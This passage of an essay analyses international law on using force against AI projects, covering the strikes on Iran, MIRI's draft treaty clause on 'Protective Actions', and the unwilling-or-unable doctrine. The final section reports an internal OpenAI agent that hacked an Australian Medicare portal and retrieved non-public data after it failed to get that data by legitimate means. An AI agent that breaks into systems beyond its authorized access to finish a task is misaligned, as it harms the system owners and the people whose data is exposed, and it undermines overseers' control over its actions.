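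When the Security Council met on June 22, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. According to the United Nations' summary, *United States Bombing of Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Marks ‘Perilous Turn’*, Sierra Leone's delegate objected that the United States had neither the Council's authorization nor a clear claim that it was responding to an imminent attack. Pakistan and Algeria argued that attacks on nuclear facilities under inspection, or used for peaceful purposes, break international law. Russia and China asked members to support a draft resolution condemning the strikes, but the Council did not adopt it. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had already condemned Israel's attack.

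Western governments mostly avoided the question of whether the strikes on Iran were legal. Britain said that the United States had acted to reduce the threat from Iran's program and that British forces had taken no part. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, praised Israel for doing "the dirty work", as Law Times reported in *France, Norway say US, Israel military strikes on Iran lack legal basis*. President Emmanuel Macron of France, however, saw some legitimacy in destroying Iran's nuclear facilities but "no legality in these strikes", according to AFP's *French president says US strikes on Iran not legal* (2025). Norway's prime minister agreed that the strikes lacked a legal basis. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, contrasted Europe's muted tone with the European Union's quick condemnation of Russia for attacking Ukrainian nuclear plants in 2022.

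Most legal scholars thought the strikes were unlawful. Marko Milanovic called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal" in an analysis reported by Middle East Eye, because nobody had shown that an Iranian attack was imminent. Gill thought Israel's attack looked much more like preventive war than self-defense. Schmitt thought its legality could be argued either way. He wrote for Articles of War that Iran's leaders had threatened to destroy Israel, and that if it was unclear whether they meant it, Iran should bear the risk of a mistake. But he also noted that talks were due two days later, which suggested that at least the Americans still saw some chance of a deal.

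Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen offered a different defense in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). They agreed that international law allows no preventive strikes, but argued that Iran and Israel were already at war, through the missile exchanges of 2024 and the armed groups that Iran supported. On that view, Israel was escalating an existing war and could consider a growing nuclear danger, so long as its response remained necessary and proportionate. JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, published a similar argument, which added that Israel would have met the test for an imminent attack anyway. Schmitt accepted that the two countries were in an armed conflict, but thought that after a lull in the fighting, an attack on the nuclear program was a large enough shift to need its own justification.

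Israel's best argument was probably that it was already at war, but that argument depends on a history of fighting that an AI dispute may lack. Chinese and American forces, for example, are not exchanging missiles.

### The war of February 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had finished a round of talks in Geneva and agreed to continue. They carried out nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the military command. President Donald Trump presented regime change as one of the aims. Iran replied with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases.

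The American ambassador, Michael Waltz, set out the legal case ten days later in the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He listed several aims, including protecting American forces and allies and keeping the Strait of Hormuz open to shipping. He called the war the latest stage of a conflict that his government had reported in June 2025, and recounted Iranian hostility since the 1979 seizure of the US embassy. He identified no attack that Iran was about to launch. According to Meletis's *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026), Israel also wrote to the Council, and this time both governments invoked Article 51.

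Lawyers were less divided over the 2026 attack on Iran than over the 2025 strikes. Weller (2026), in *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force the new normal*, wrote that a state's hostile attitude, however long it has lasted, does not entitle another state to use force. Just Security doubted that the fighting was one continuous war, because the US defense secretary had declared the twelve-day war over in June 2025. Shortly before the 2026 attack, Schmitt and two colleagues had written that the justification he considered in 2025 no longer existed.

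Even Shany and Cohen thought the legal case for striking Iran had become harder to make. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they pointed to the ceasefires since June and to the damage from earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear program, which had made the nuclear threat less urgent. A successful first raid reduces the danger that would justify a second, which would count against repeated raids on an AI project.

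Several governments were nevertheless friendlier than they had been in 2025. Canada and Australia said, in almost the same words, that they supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) called Canada's statement an embarrassing about-face because its prime minister had given a speech about principled foreign policy only weeks earlier. German Chancellor Merz said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect and that this was no time to lecture allies. Belgium's defense minister considered the attack "absolutely justified" and left the question of its legality to lawyers. Britain took no part in the first strikes but then let the United States use joint bases to strike Iran.

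Other states objected to the attack. Spain called it illegal, and Italy later did too. Naharnet's *Macron says US, Israel acted 'outside international law' in Iran strikes* reports that Macron described the operation as "outside international law" but gave Iran the main responsibility for the situation. Oman, which had mediated the nuclear talks, called the American action a violation of international law, according to PBS. China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. At the Council's emergency meeting, Colombia's delegate warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defense, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*.

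On March 11 the Council adopted the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, which condemned Iran's missile and drone attacks against the Gulf states and Jordan. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 136 co-sponsors in *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026). Many governments were angry that Iran had fired on countries that had not attacked it, and the United States would have vetoed a resolution against itself, so the number of co-sponsors should not be read as approval of the American and Israeli strikes.

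### Whether the law is changing

| Attack | Attacker's legal claim | Security Council | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, June 1981 | Self-defense against a future nuclear threat | Condemned Israel, 15 to 0 | Wide condemnation; some American approval after 1991 |
| Al Kibar, September 2007 | None at the time; Israel admitted the strike in 2018 | Took no action | Very little, apart from Syria and North Korea |
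| Iran, June 2025 | Israel: an imminent threat and earlier Iranian attacks. United States: collective self-defense of Israel | Divided; no condemnation | Arab states, Russia and China opposed; most Western governments avoided the legal question |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Article 51, an ongoing conflict and decades of hostility | Condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbors | Canada and Australia supportive; Spain, France, Oman, Russia and China critical |

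Judged only by the Security Council's responses, the ban on preventive strikes might seem to be weakening. In 1981 the United States and Britain voted to condemn a raid on one unfinished reactor. In 2026 the United States helped to kill a head of state in a much larger attack, and Britain would not say whether the attack was legal. In the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, Davit Khachatryan warns that the allies' vague statements support the idea that a state may attack based on its own estimate of what another might later build. That idea has no natural limit and would cover advanced AI as easily as enriched uranium. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) concludes that the Charter's version of self-defense now survives only as vocabulary.

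Shany and Cohen think many policymakers no longer expect international law to deal with the most serious threats. They see signs that states may be reviving a "right of self-preservation", a nineteenth-century doctrine that put a state's survival above its other legal duties. People who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone would find such a right very useful, but Shany and Cohen call the prospect "highly problematic" because any government could claim it.

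Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to their article, rejects the idea that the attackers were trying to improve the law, because a state that breaks a rule to change it must offer a new rule that everyone can use, and neither Israel nor the United States did. They also did not try to win a majority in the Security Council or take their case to the General Assembly. The reply argues that they thought the ban on force should not apply to them, while most of the UN's 193 members still depend on it. Ukraine and Taiwan, which live under threat from much stronger neighbors, would gain nothing from a general right to attack first.

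The International Court of Justice's earlier judgment in *Nicaragua* supports this view. The Court held that a state that breaks a rule confirms it if the state defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule. Waltz claimed that the United States was defending itself and its allies, not that states may now bomb a country to stop a weapons program. By the Court's reasoning, his letter is evidence that the ban still stands, even if nobody believes his claim.

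This principle can be too reassuring, because the exception will expand without any change in wording if a government calls 47 years of hostility an armed attack and nobody objects. In 2026, however, many governments did object. Most governments that supported the strikes endorsed the goal of keeping nuclear weapons from Iran but offered no legal theory. Gill adds that a new exception to the ban on force would need acceptance from nearly every state, because the ban is widely regarded as a peremptory norm. The statements of Canada, Australia and a few others fall far short of that level of acceptance.

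Powerful states have been breaking a rule that most states still affirm. The rule has not yet changed, but the likely penalties for breaking it have shrunk. In 1981 Israel faced unanimous condemnation by the Security Council and a delay in its arms deliveries. The attackers of 2026 had a veto on the Council, and Iran had few supporters left after killing thousands of protesters in January. A government thinking of bombing a data center might conclude from these cases that it would get away with it if the target were weak and unpopular enough, but not that it had a right to do so.

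### Why an AI case would be harder to defend

Even that lesson may not apply to AI, because other states would have much less evidence to judge by. In 2025 they could read the IAEA's findings on Iran. Inspectors had caught Iran hiding things but had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. No comparable body inspects AI projects. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center, other governments would have to take either its word or China's for what the model could do. Many would believe neither because of the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003, which Russia's delegate brought up in the Council in both 2025 and 2026.

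Bombing might also destroy the evidence. At Al Kibar, the IAEA had to rely on uranium particles, old satellite pictures and information from other governments because Syria had removed the wreckage. After a strike on a data center, investigators might find burned chips and no record of what had been running on them. If they later obtained a copy of a model, they would still have to show that it was the one from the data center and that further training would have made it dangerous.

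Governments also agree roughly on what makes a nuclear program alarming. Weapons usually contain uranium enriched to around 90 percent, while civilian power reactors mostly need less than 5 percent. Before the 2025 attack, Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as about enough for a bomb. Governments could still disagree about whether Iran meant to build one, but they were arguing from the same figures.

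There is no comparable figure for AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Developers who cross that threshold take on duties such as testing and incident reporting, but no government treats it as the point where catastrophe begins. The chips used for training can also run ordinary business software. An observer might estimate the size of a training run from a building's electricity use, but not what the finished model could do.

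Iraq, Syria and Iran had all joined the NPT and promised not to build nuclear weapons. A state that trains a powerful AI model has made no such promise unless it has signed an agreement about AI, so an attacker could not accuse it of breaking its word. The attacker might well be training similar models itself. The Security Council raised a similar objection in 1981, when it told Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, and the Arab League's observer repeated it in 2026. The United States or China would find the objection harder to answer over AI, since each could be accused of bombing its main competitor.

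States' reactions would also depend on the target. Iran had threatened Israel for decades, and both the Israeli and the American letters relied heavily on that record. An AI project might belong to a country that has threatened no one and has many trading partners. If the raid cut off computing for foreign banks and hospitals, their governments would also have complaints, and some of those governments might be the attacker's allies.

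Critics of the strikes on Iraq and Iran repeatedly objected that the attacker had not given diplomacy a fair chance. Kirkpatrick gave that as her only reason for voting against Israel in 1981, and both attacks on Iran came while more talks were planned. A coalition acting against an AI project could meet much of that objection by offering inspections, publishing its evidence and negotiating until the other side refused. But it would need enough time to do so, and a developer can train a large AI model in a few months. The IAEA took more than three and a half years after the raid on Al Kibar to decide that the building was very likely a reactor.

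## Whether a treaty can authorize force against states that break it

A state that signs an AI agreement accepts a definition of what it may not do, and it could also accept a penalty for doing it. That would answer the objections that the target of a strike never agreed to any limits and that there is no agreed definition of a dangerous AI project. The fullest attempt to write such a penalty is Article XII of a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would let states destroy each other's AI hardware in "Protective Actions".

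The draft has two main versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), followed in November. Their rules on force are almost the same, but the September version creates a world agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council, while the November version creates a coalition whose Council initially consists of the United States and China. Both drafts say that their authors are "not well-versed in international law".

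### What Article XII allows

Any party may act alone, without asking the Council first. The party needs "credible evidence" that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is doing prohibited work aimed at superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. Imminence here refers to the prohibited work, whereas in the law of self-defense it refers to an attack.

Another article makes the aim easy to prove, because the parties must assume that a project is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without permission. The limit is 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk". Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, according to Scher and colleagues. The draft would therefore permit an attack on a training run smaller than that of DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download.

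Protective Actions "should be used as a last resort", after measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The rule has an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since a developer can finish a large training run in a few months, an attacker could nearly always claim the exception. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the rule requires states to exhaust the alternatives except in emergencies, but the draft requires only that other approaches come first.

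The permitted measures range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on hardware. The attacker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and may not annex territory or use the operation to change a regime. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and when it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has ended, once the owner has verifiably given up or lost the chips, or once the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

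The other parties, including the target if it has joined the treaty, promise not to retaliate, impose sanctions or call the strike aggression. But the promise covers only "measured" actions that meet the article's requirements, so a government that thought the strike unjustified could say the promise did not apply.

The Executive Council reviews each strike afterward. If it finds that the attacker acted unnecessarily, disproportionately or against the wrong target, it can impose the penalties in Article XI(3), which include sanctions and the loss of AI hardware. Article XI(3)(d) also lets the Council recommend Protective Actions against a state that has broken the agreement. The drafters set short deadlines for disputes (36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it), hoping that parties would wait for a ruling, but the parties don't have to.

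### The drafters' reasons and precedents

Arms control treaties usually leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues made it explicit because their plan depends on deterrence, and they thought explicit rules would deter better and make abuse of force harder. They expect leaders who understand the danger to use force against a rogue project regardless of a treaty's terms. Their argument has some merit, since a published procedure would at least give other governments a standard to hold the attacker to.

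The agreement is less clear about where the right to strike comes from. Article XII "authorizes" Protective Actions but also presents them as self-defense under Article 51, and MIRI now writes that the agreement "acknowledges" a right to conduct them. States that already had this right would not need a treaty to grant it. But the usual tests for self-defense suggest that they lack it, in which case a treaty that only acknowledges the right would not give it to them.

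Most of the precedents the drafters cite are past actions by states, which were not necessarily lawful. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 bombing of Iran, which most legal scholars thought unlawful. The only codified rule the drafters cite is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives the decision to use force to the Security Council, not to individual states. For the article on withdrawal, they cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council could impose those sanctions because North Korea still belonged to the UN, and the resolution did not authorize force.

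### A party that consented in advance

A government can invite foreign troops into its country. Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the state sending them commits no wrong if the consent is valid and the troops stay within its limits. It is harder to say whether a state can consent years in advance to force that it objects to when the time comes.

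Buchan and Tsagourias (2023) argue in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* that a treaty can authorize force against a state that breaks it. They hold that the ban on force does not cover a military operation the state has consented to, whether it consented recently or in a treaty. The consent belongs to the state, so a new government cannot cancel it just by objecting. Buchan and Tsagourias were writing about West African states that had agreed to intervention after coups, and they point out that no junta would invite foreign troops to remove it. Likewise, a government caught running a secret AI project would not invite foreign troops to stop it.

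Buchan and Tsagourias quote several scholars who disagree. Olivier Corten thinks that only consent given at the time can stop an armed operation from counting as force against the state. Erika de Wet argues that customary law lets a state withdraw its consent to force whenever it likes. Giorgio Gaja, reporting to the International Law Commission in 2006, accepted that a state may agree to a specific intervention. But he thought that a general permission for another state to intervene "on its own initiative" would conflict with a peremptory norm.

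Gaja's objection fits Article XII almost exactly, because it lets any party decide by itself to bomb another. The West African agreements leave that decision to a common body. Buchan and Tsagourias rely partly on this, describing the underlying treaty as a kind of constitution under which members handed over some of their powers. So even the defenders of advance consent have defended something more restrained than Article XII.

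If the critics are right, the whole treaty might be void, not only Article XII. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm when states concluded it. Under Article 44 of the Convention, states cannot save the rest by removing the offending clause, so the training limits and chip inspections would be void too. Buchan and Tsagourias avoid this result because they hold that the general ban on force is not peremptory. The drafters could reduce the risk by putting Protective Actions in a separate protocol. They already expect states to spread the draft's contents over several agreements.

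Article 103 of the UN Charter raises a similar problem because it gives members' Charter duties priority over their other treaties. Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, suggests that valid consent avoids the conflict, because the Charter's ban does not apply to force that a state has accepted. This argument still depends on whether the consent is valid. Article 103 would also limit the promise not to retaliate. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against an attacker, the parties would have to impose them despite Article XII.

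### How advance consent has worked

The best-known test came in Cyprus. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, which Cyprus signed, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new republic's independence and constitution. If they could not act together, each could "take action with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. In July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Greece overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Britain declined to intervene jointly, and five days after the coup Turkey landed troops. Kareklas reports in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* that Rauf Denktash, the Turkish Cypriot leader, wrote that the treaty left Turkey no alternative but to act alone.

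Lawyers still argue about whether "action" included military force and whether Cyprus could have agreed to that. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention on the day of the landing, but did not rule on the treaty. The coup collapsed within days, but in August Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. The guarantors had promised to oppose partition, and the treaty allowed them to act for only one purpose. Article XII contains similar limits, which would also depend on the attacker's willingness to stop.

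African states have written more recent clauses. Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000, lets the Union intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. A 1999 protocol of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) lets the bloc intervene when an elected government is overthrown, if two-thirds of its Mediation and Security Council agree.

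Neither organization has clearly relied on such a clause alone to send troops against a government's will. In December 2015 the African Union told Burundi to accept peacekeepers or face intervention, but dropped the plan after Burundi refused. ECOWAS sent troops into The Gambia in 2017, when Yahya Jammeh would not leave office after losing an election. But Senegal, which led the operation, justified it by citing an appeal from the winner, Adama Barrow. After the 2023 coup in Niger, ECOWAS gave the junta a week to restore the president or face military action. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war against them, and ECOWAS never invaded.

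Niyo thinks the cases of The Gambia and Burundi support the need for fresh consent. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that it was unclear whether Burundi's situation was grave enough for Article 4(h), and that very few states objected on legal grounds. Birath (2024), in *How Africa Shapes International Law*, goes further and argues that ECOWAS has established a legal practice of intervening by prior consent or on behalf of elected leaders. The record seems too thin to establish a practice of intervening by prior consent, because when ECOWAS used force in 2017, it relied on an invitation despite having a treaty clause available.

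Article 53 of the UN Charter is another obstacle, because it requires regional organizations to get the Security Council's authorization for enforcement action. ECOWAS intervened in Liberia in 1990 without that authorization, and the Council expressed support only later. A worldwide AI coalition would hardly count as regional, but its members would still have to obey the Charter's general ban on force.

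### A party that withdraws its consent

A government that learned of a coming airstrike would presumably withdraw its consent at once. If de Wet is right, that withdrawal would be effective. The International Court of Justice took a similar view of an informal arrangement in 2005, when it held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any particular formality. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that a state that gave its consent formally must follow the treaty's procedure to withdraw it. Under the draft agreement, withdrawal takes twelve months, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

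Article XV(4) keeps a state that has left "subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that it is working toward superintelligence. The drafters had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A treaty can make some duties outlast a state's membership, and a lawyer for the coalition would probably say that Article XV(4) does this. But the draft calls the departed state a non-party, and Buchan and Tsagourias think that consent of this kind lasts only until a state leaves. A permission that a state can never revoke is hard to call consent. A cautious government might also refuse to join because of this provision.

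### A state that never joined

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty binds only the states that accept it. In Alioto's example of a French data center in Paris, France has not joined the AI agreement. The members could refuse to sell France chips, but the agreement would give them no right to bomb the site. France could treat a strike as an armed attack and ask its allies for help. If Germany had joined the agreement, it would have promised not to retaliate for a lawful Protective Action, but its NATO membership would commit it to helping France.

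Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could persuade nearly every other state to join. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, however, a treaty is void if a state was forced into it by an unlawful threat of force, such as a threat to bomb states that refuse to join. Economic pressure does not clearly make a treaty void, so it would be legally safer for the coalition to use sanctions and access to chips.

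The Security Council could bind states outside the treaty by imposing the training limits itself, because all UN members must carry out its binding decisions. The United States and China would need seven more votes and no veto from the other three permanent members. The draft mentions the Council only as somewhere to appeal before using force, and could give it a much larger role.

### Iraq and the revival argument

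The drafters also cite Operation Desert Fox, which depended on authority from the Security Council. In November 1990 the Council had authorized states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the area. In April 1991 it set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and accept inspections. When the chief inspector reported in December 1998 that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. They argued that Iraq's breach had revived the 1990 authorization. Russia and China objected that only the Council could decide this.

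Both governments used the argument again for the invasion of 2003. This time they also cited a resolution from November 2002, in which the Council had found Iraq in "material breach" and given it a final opportunity to comply. The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on March 7 that there was a reasonable case for the argument but that a further resolution would be safer. Ten days later, though the Council had passed no such resolution, he told Parliament that the authority existed. A Dutch inquiry concluded in 2010 that the Council's resolutions had not authorized the war.

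Even if the revival argument were sound, it would not help the parties to an AI agreement, because they would have no earlier authorization to revive. A serious breach of a treaty lets the other parties suspend it. They may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break their own obligations to the state that broke the treaty. But the International Law Commission's Article 50 excludes force from countermeasures.

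If the Council authorized force when the agreement began, it could avoid another argument like the one over Iraq by stating who decides that a breach has occurred and when the authorization expires. If the authorization had no expiry date, any permanent member could keep it in place by vetoing its repeal.

### Who would judge the strike

The two versions of the draft differ greatly when the attacker sits on the Executive Council. Under the September rules, the Council decides most matters by majority vote and reports its review to a conference of all parties. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on the Executive Council but no veto. If the United States bombed a data center without good reason, it could vote in its own favor, but the other members could outvote it.

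Under the November rules, the Council acts only by consensus. Its two initial members are the United States and China, so neither could be found at fault for a strike unless it agreed. In a 1925 dispute over the border between Turkey and Iraq, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the parties' own votes did not count toward the unanimity that the League of Nations Council needed. That principle might help if the November rules' Council gained members beyond the first two. Until then, it would not help much if the United States bombed China, because both members would be parties to the dispute and neither vote would count.

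The consensus rule also covers surprise inspections. If China suspected a secret training run in Nevada, the United States could block an inspection, and China would have to rely on its own intelligence. The United States could also block the Council from recommending a Protective Action, but Article XII would still let China launch one. The rule therefore makes it easier for the two strongest parties to attack each other than to inspect each other. A state outside the agreement would be even worse off, since only parties can bring a complaint under Article XI.

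In June 1946 the U.S. representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed the opposite arrangement for nuclear weapons: an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work, and no state could veto the "condign punishment" of violators. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, and the United States would have kept its own bombs until the controls were in place. The November draft avoids that dispute by giving both leading powers a veto. This may make them more likely to sign, but it leaves smaller states without an impartial judge.

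## Force against private AI companies on another state's soil

The data center in Paris might well belong to a private company, and the French government might have done little more than approve the building. A coalition that bombed it could say it was fighting the company, not France. Governments have made this argument for decades when attacking armed groups in countries they were not at war with. Lawyers call it the unwilling-or-unable doctrine.

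### What the doctrine requires

Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a non-state group may strike the group abroad if the state where it is based (the host state) will not or cannot stop it. Ashley Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, treats this test as part of the rule that force in self-defense must be necessary. If the host state is willing and able to deal with the group, the victim state has no need to use force there and must leave the task to the host. Otherwise, the victim state may use only as much force as it needs to suppress the threat.

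Deeks found that states had relied on the test for more than a century without explaining it, so she drew six factors from their practice. The victim should first seek the host's consent or cooperation. It should consider what kind of threat the group poses, and ask the host to act and allow time for a response. It should reasonably assess the host's control and capacity, judge whether the measures the host proposes would work, and consider the two governments' earlier dealings.

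She applied these factors to Colombia's March 2008 bombing of a camp just inside Ecuador run by the FARC, a Colombian rebel group. Colombia had not asked Ecuador to act first, and the Organization of American States declared within days that the raid had violated Ecuador's sovereignty. American officials likewise gave Pakistan no notice of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, because they feared a leak. A coalition might worry that a warning would give an AI company time to copy its model weights abroad. Attackers thus have the most reason not to ask the host state to act first when that request would be its only chance to prevent the strike.

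### The letters on Syria

Russia, Israel and Turkey had used the argument before 2014. Turkey, for example, told the UN in 1996 that it could strike Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq because Iraq had failed in its duty to prevent attacks from its territory. But most of the modern debate is about the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), which by the summer of 2014 held large parts of both Iraq and Syria. Foreign forces needed no special doctrine to bomb ISIS in Iraq because Iraq had invited them, but Syria had not.

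On September 23, 2014, US ambassador Samantha Power wrote to the UN that the United States was defending itself and, at Iraq's request, Iraq. She argued that states may use force in self-defense on another state's territory when that state is unwilling or unable to prevent attacks from it, and that Syria had shown that it could not and would not confront ISIS. Canada, Turkey and Australia made the same argument in letters in 2015. Germany relied more narrowly on Syria's loss of control over the land ISIS held, while Britain and France cited self-defense without stating the "unwilling or unable" test.

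Syria protested that it was fighting ISIS itself and would cooperate with anyone who coordinated with it. The United States refused to work with President Assad's government. This refusal was politically understandable, but it is hard to reconcile with a test that puts the host state's cooperation first.

### The objections

The International Court of Justice has given the doctrine little support. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank, it described Article 51 as recognizing self-defense against an armed attack "by one State" on another. It noted that Israel had not blamed a foreign state for the attacks on it. The Court also relied on the attacks having come from territory Israel controlled, so the opinion can be read narrowly. Several judges objected that the words "by one State" do not appear in Article 51.

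A year later, in *Armed Activities*, the Court rejected Uganda's claim that it had invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo in self-defense against rebels based there. The rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congolese state. The Court said it therefore did not need to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces, and two judges criticized it for avoiding the question.

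Many governments have opposed the doctrine more directly. In 2018 the 33-member Community of Latin American and Caribbean States expressed concern about the growing number of letters that cited Article 51 to justify force against terrorists, often after the fact. In February 2021 Mexico convened a meeting of Security Council members on the subject, where it warned against widening the exceptions to the ban on force. Brazil maintains that only an attack attributable to a state triggers self-defense.

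Scholars disagree about how many states accept the "unwilling or unable" test. In February 2015, Kevin Jon Heller counted two, the United States and Britain, in *The Absence of Practice Supporting the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (Opinio Juris, 2015). He objected that Deeks had added Jordan, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq merely because they had attacked ISIS in Syria. A state can join a bombing campaign without accepting its allies' legal theory. In *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (Opinio Juris, 2015), Heller also cited the 22 members of the Arab League as evidence against the test, and noted that Deeks herself had found no state that clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation.

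Heller's count was soon out of date, since Canada, Turkey and Australia sent their letters later that year. In *Who Is on Board with “Unwilling or Unable”?*, Deeks and a co-author described a growing number of states that accept the doctrine, though they acknowledged the debate over whether it had become customary law. In *Self-defence against non-State actors*, Brunnée and Toope (2018) concluded that the doctrine's supporters were mainly Western and that it lacked consistent, widespread backing. Their conclusion seems right. The doctrine has more support than Schmitt's last-window test, but a coalition that used it to justify force against an AI company would be relying on a disputed rule.

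### A company in a state outside the agreement

Even if the doctrine is good law, it doesn't apply to the data center in Paris. Deeks's test applies after a group has carried out an armed attack and while it still poses a threat. The United States could cite ISIS's capture of Iraqi cities, but the coalition would have only a training run to cite. Lawyers who accept self-defense before an attack would still want evidence that one was imminent.

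The company also has no hostile purpose. ISIS and the FARC were fighting the governments that bombed them, while an AI company probably wants to sell its model to the coalition's citizens. The company might be reckless, but its recklessness is not attributable to France unless the French government directed or controlled the work.

France is also able to stop the project. It has inspectors, courts and police, and could have the electricity cut off the same day. The coalition would have to argue that France is unwilling, but the doctrine was meant for host states that fail to act against groups attacking other countries. France might have examined the model, imposed its own safety rules and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. It would then be disagreeing with the coalition about the size of a disputed risk, and it never joined the agreement the coalition is enforcing. If that counted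 as unwillingness, states could enforce their own safety standards abroad by force. Germany, which closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023, could claim that France is unwilling to deal with the risk from French reactors.

### A host that has promised to stop the project

The coalition's case improves if the host has joined the agreement and then lost control of the site. In a member state at civil war, for example, a militia might guard a data center in return for a share of the company's income. The government would already have accepted that the project is prohibited, and it would plainly be unable to close it. There would still be no armed attack, but the coalition might not need the doctrine, because the government could invite the coalition's forces in, as Iraq did in 2014. If the government refused, its earlier promise to shut down prohibited projects would not by itself permit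 other states to bomb them.

A domestic court order blocking the closure would be a weak excuse for a government's failure to act, since under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention a state may not rely on its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. The other members could hold the state responsible for the breach.

Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, object to treating unable and unwilling host states as interchangeable. A government that knowingly shelters attackers shares the blame for what they do, but one that is too weak to stop them may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, in *Armed Activities*, the International Court of Justice would not infer that the Congolese government had tolerated the anti-Ugandan rebels just because it had failed to act against them in remote mountains where it had no presence.

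### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI system belonging to OpenAI, a private company, broke into a foreign government's computers. OpenAI had asked the system, an internal agent that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

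OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days later. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, and the government closed the portal. It also began an inquiry into, among other things, whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). OpenAI apologized, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers in October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

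In November the government announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. It also agreed to consider a new criminal offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

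None of these measures targeted the United States, where OpenAI is based. The case is weak evidence of how a government would react to a disaster, because Albanese called the direct effects minor and Australia and the United States are close allies. Australia also had leverage because OpenAI wants to do business there. A company with no Australian customers would have had less reason to apologize.

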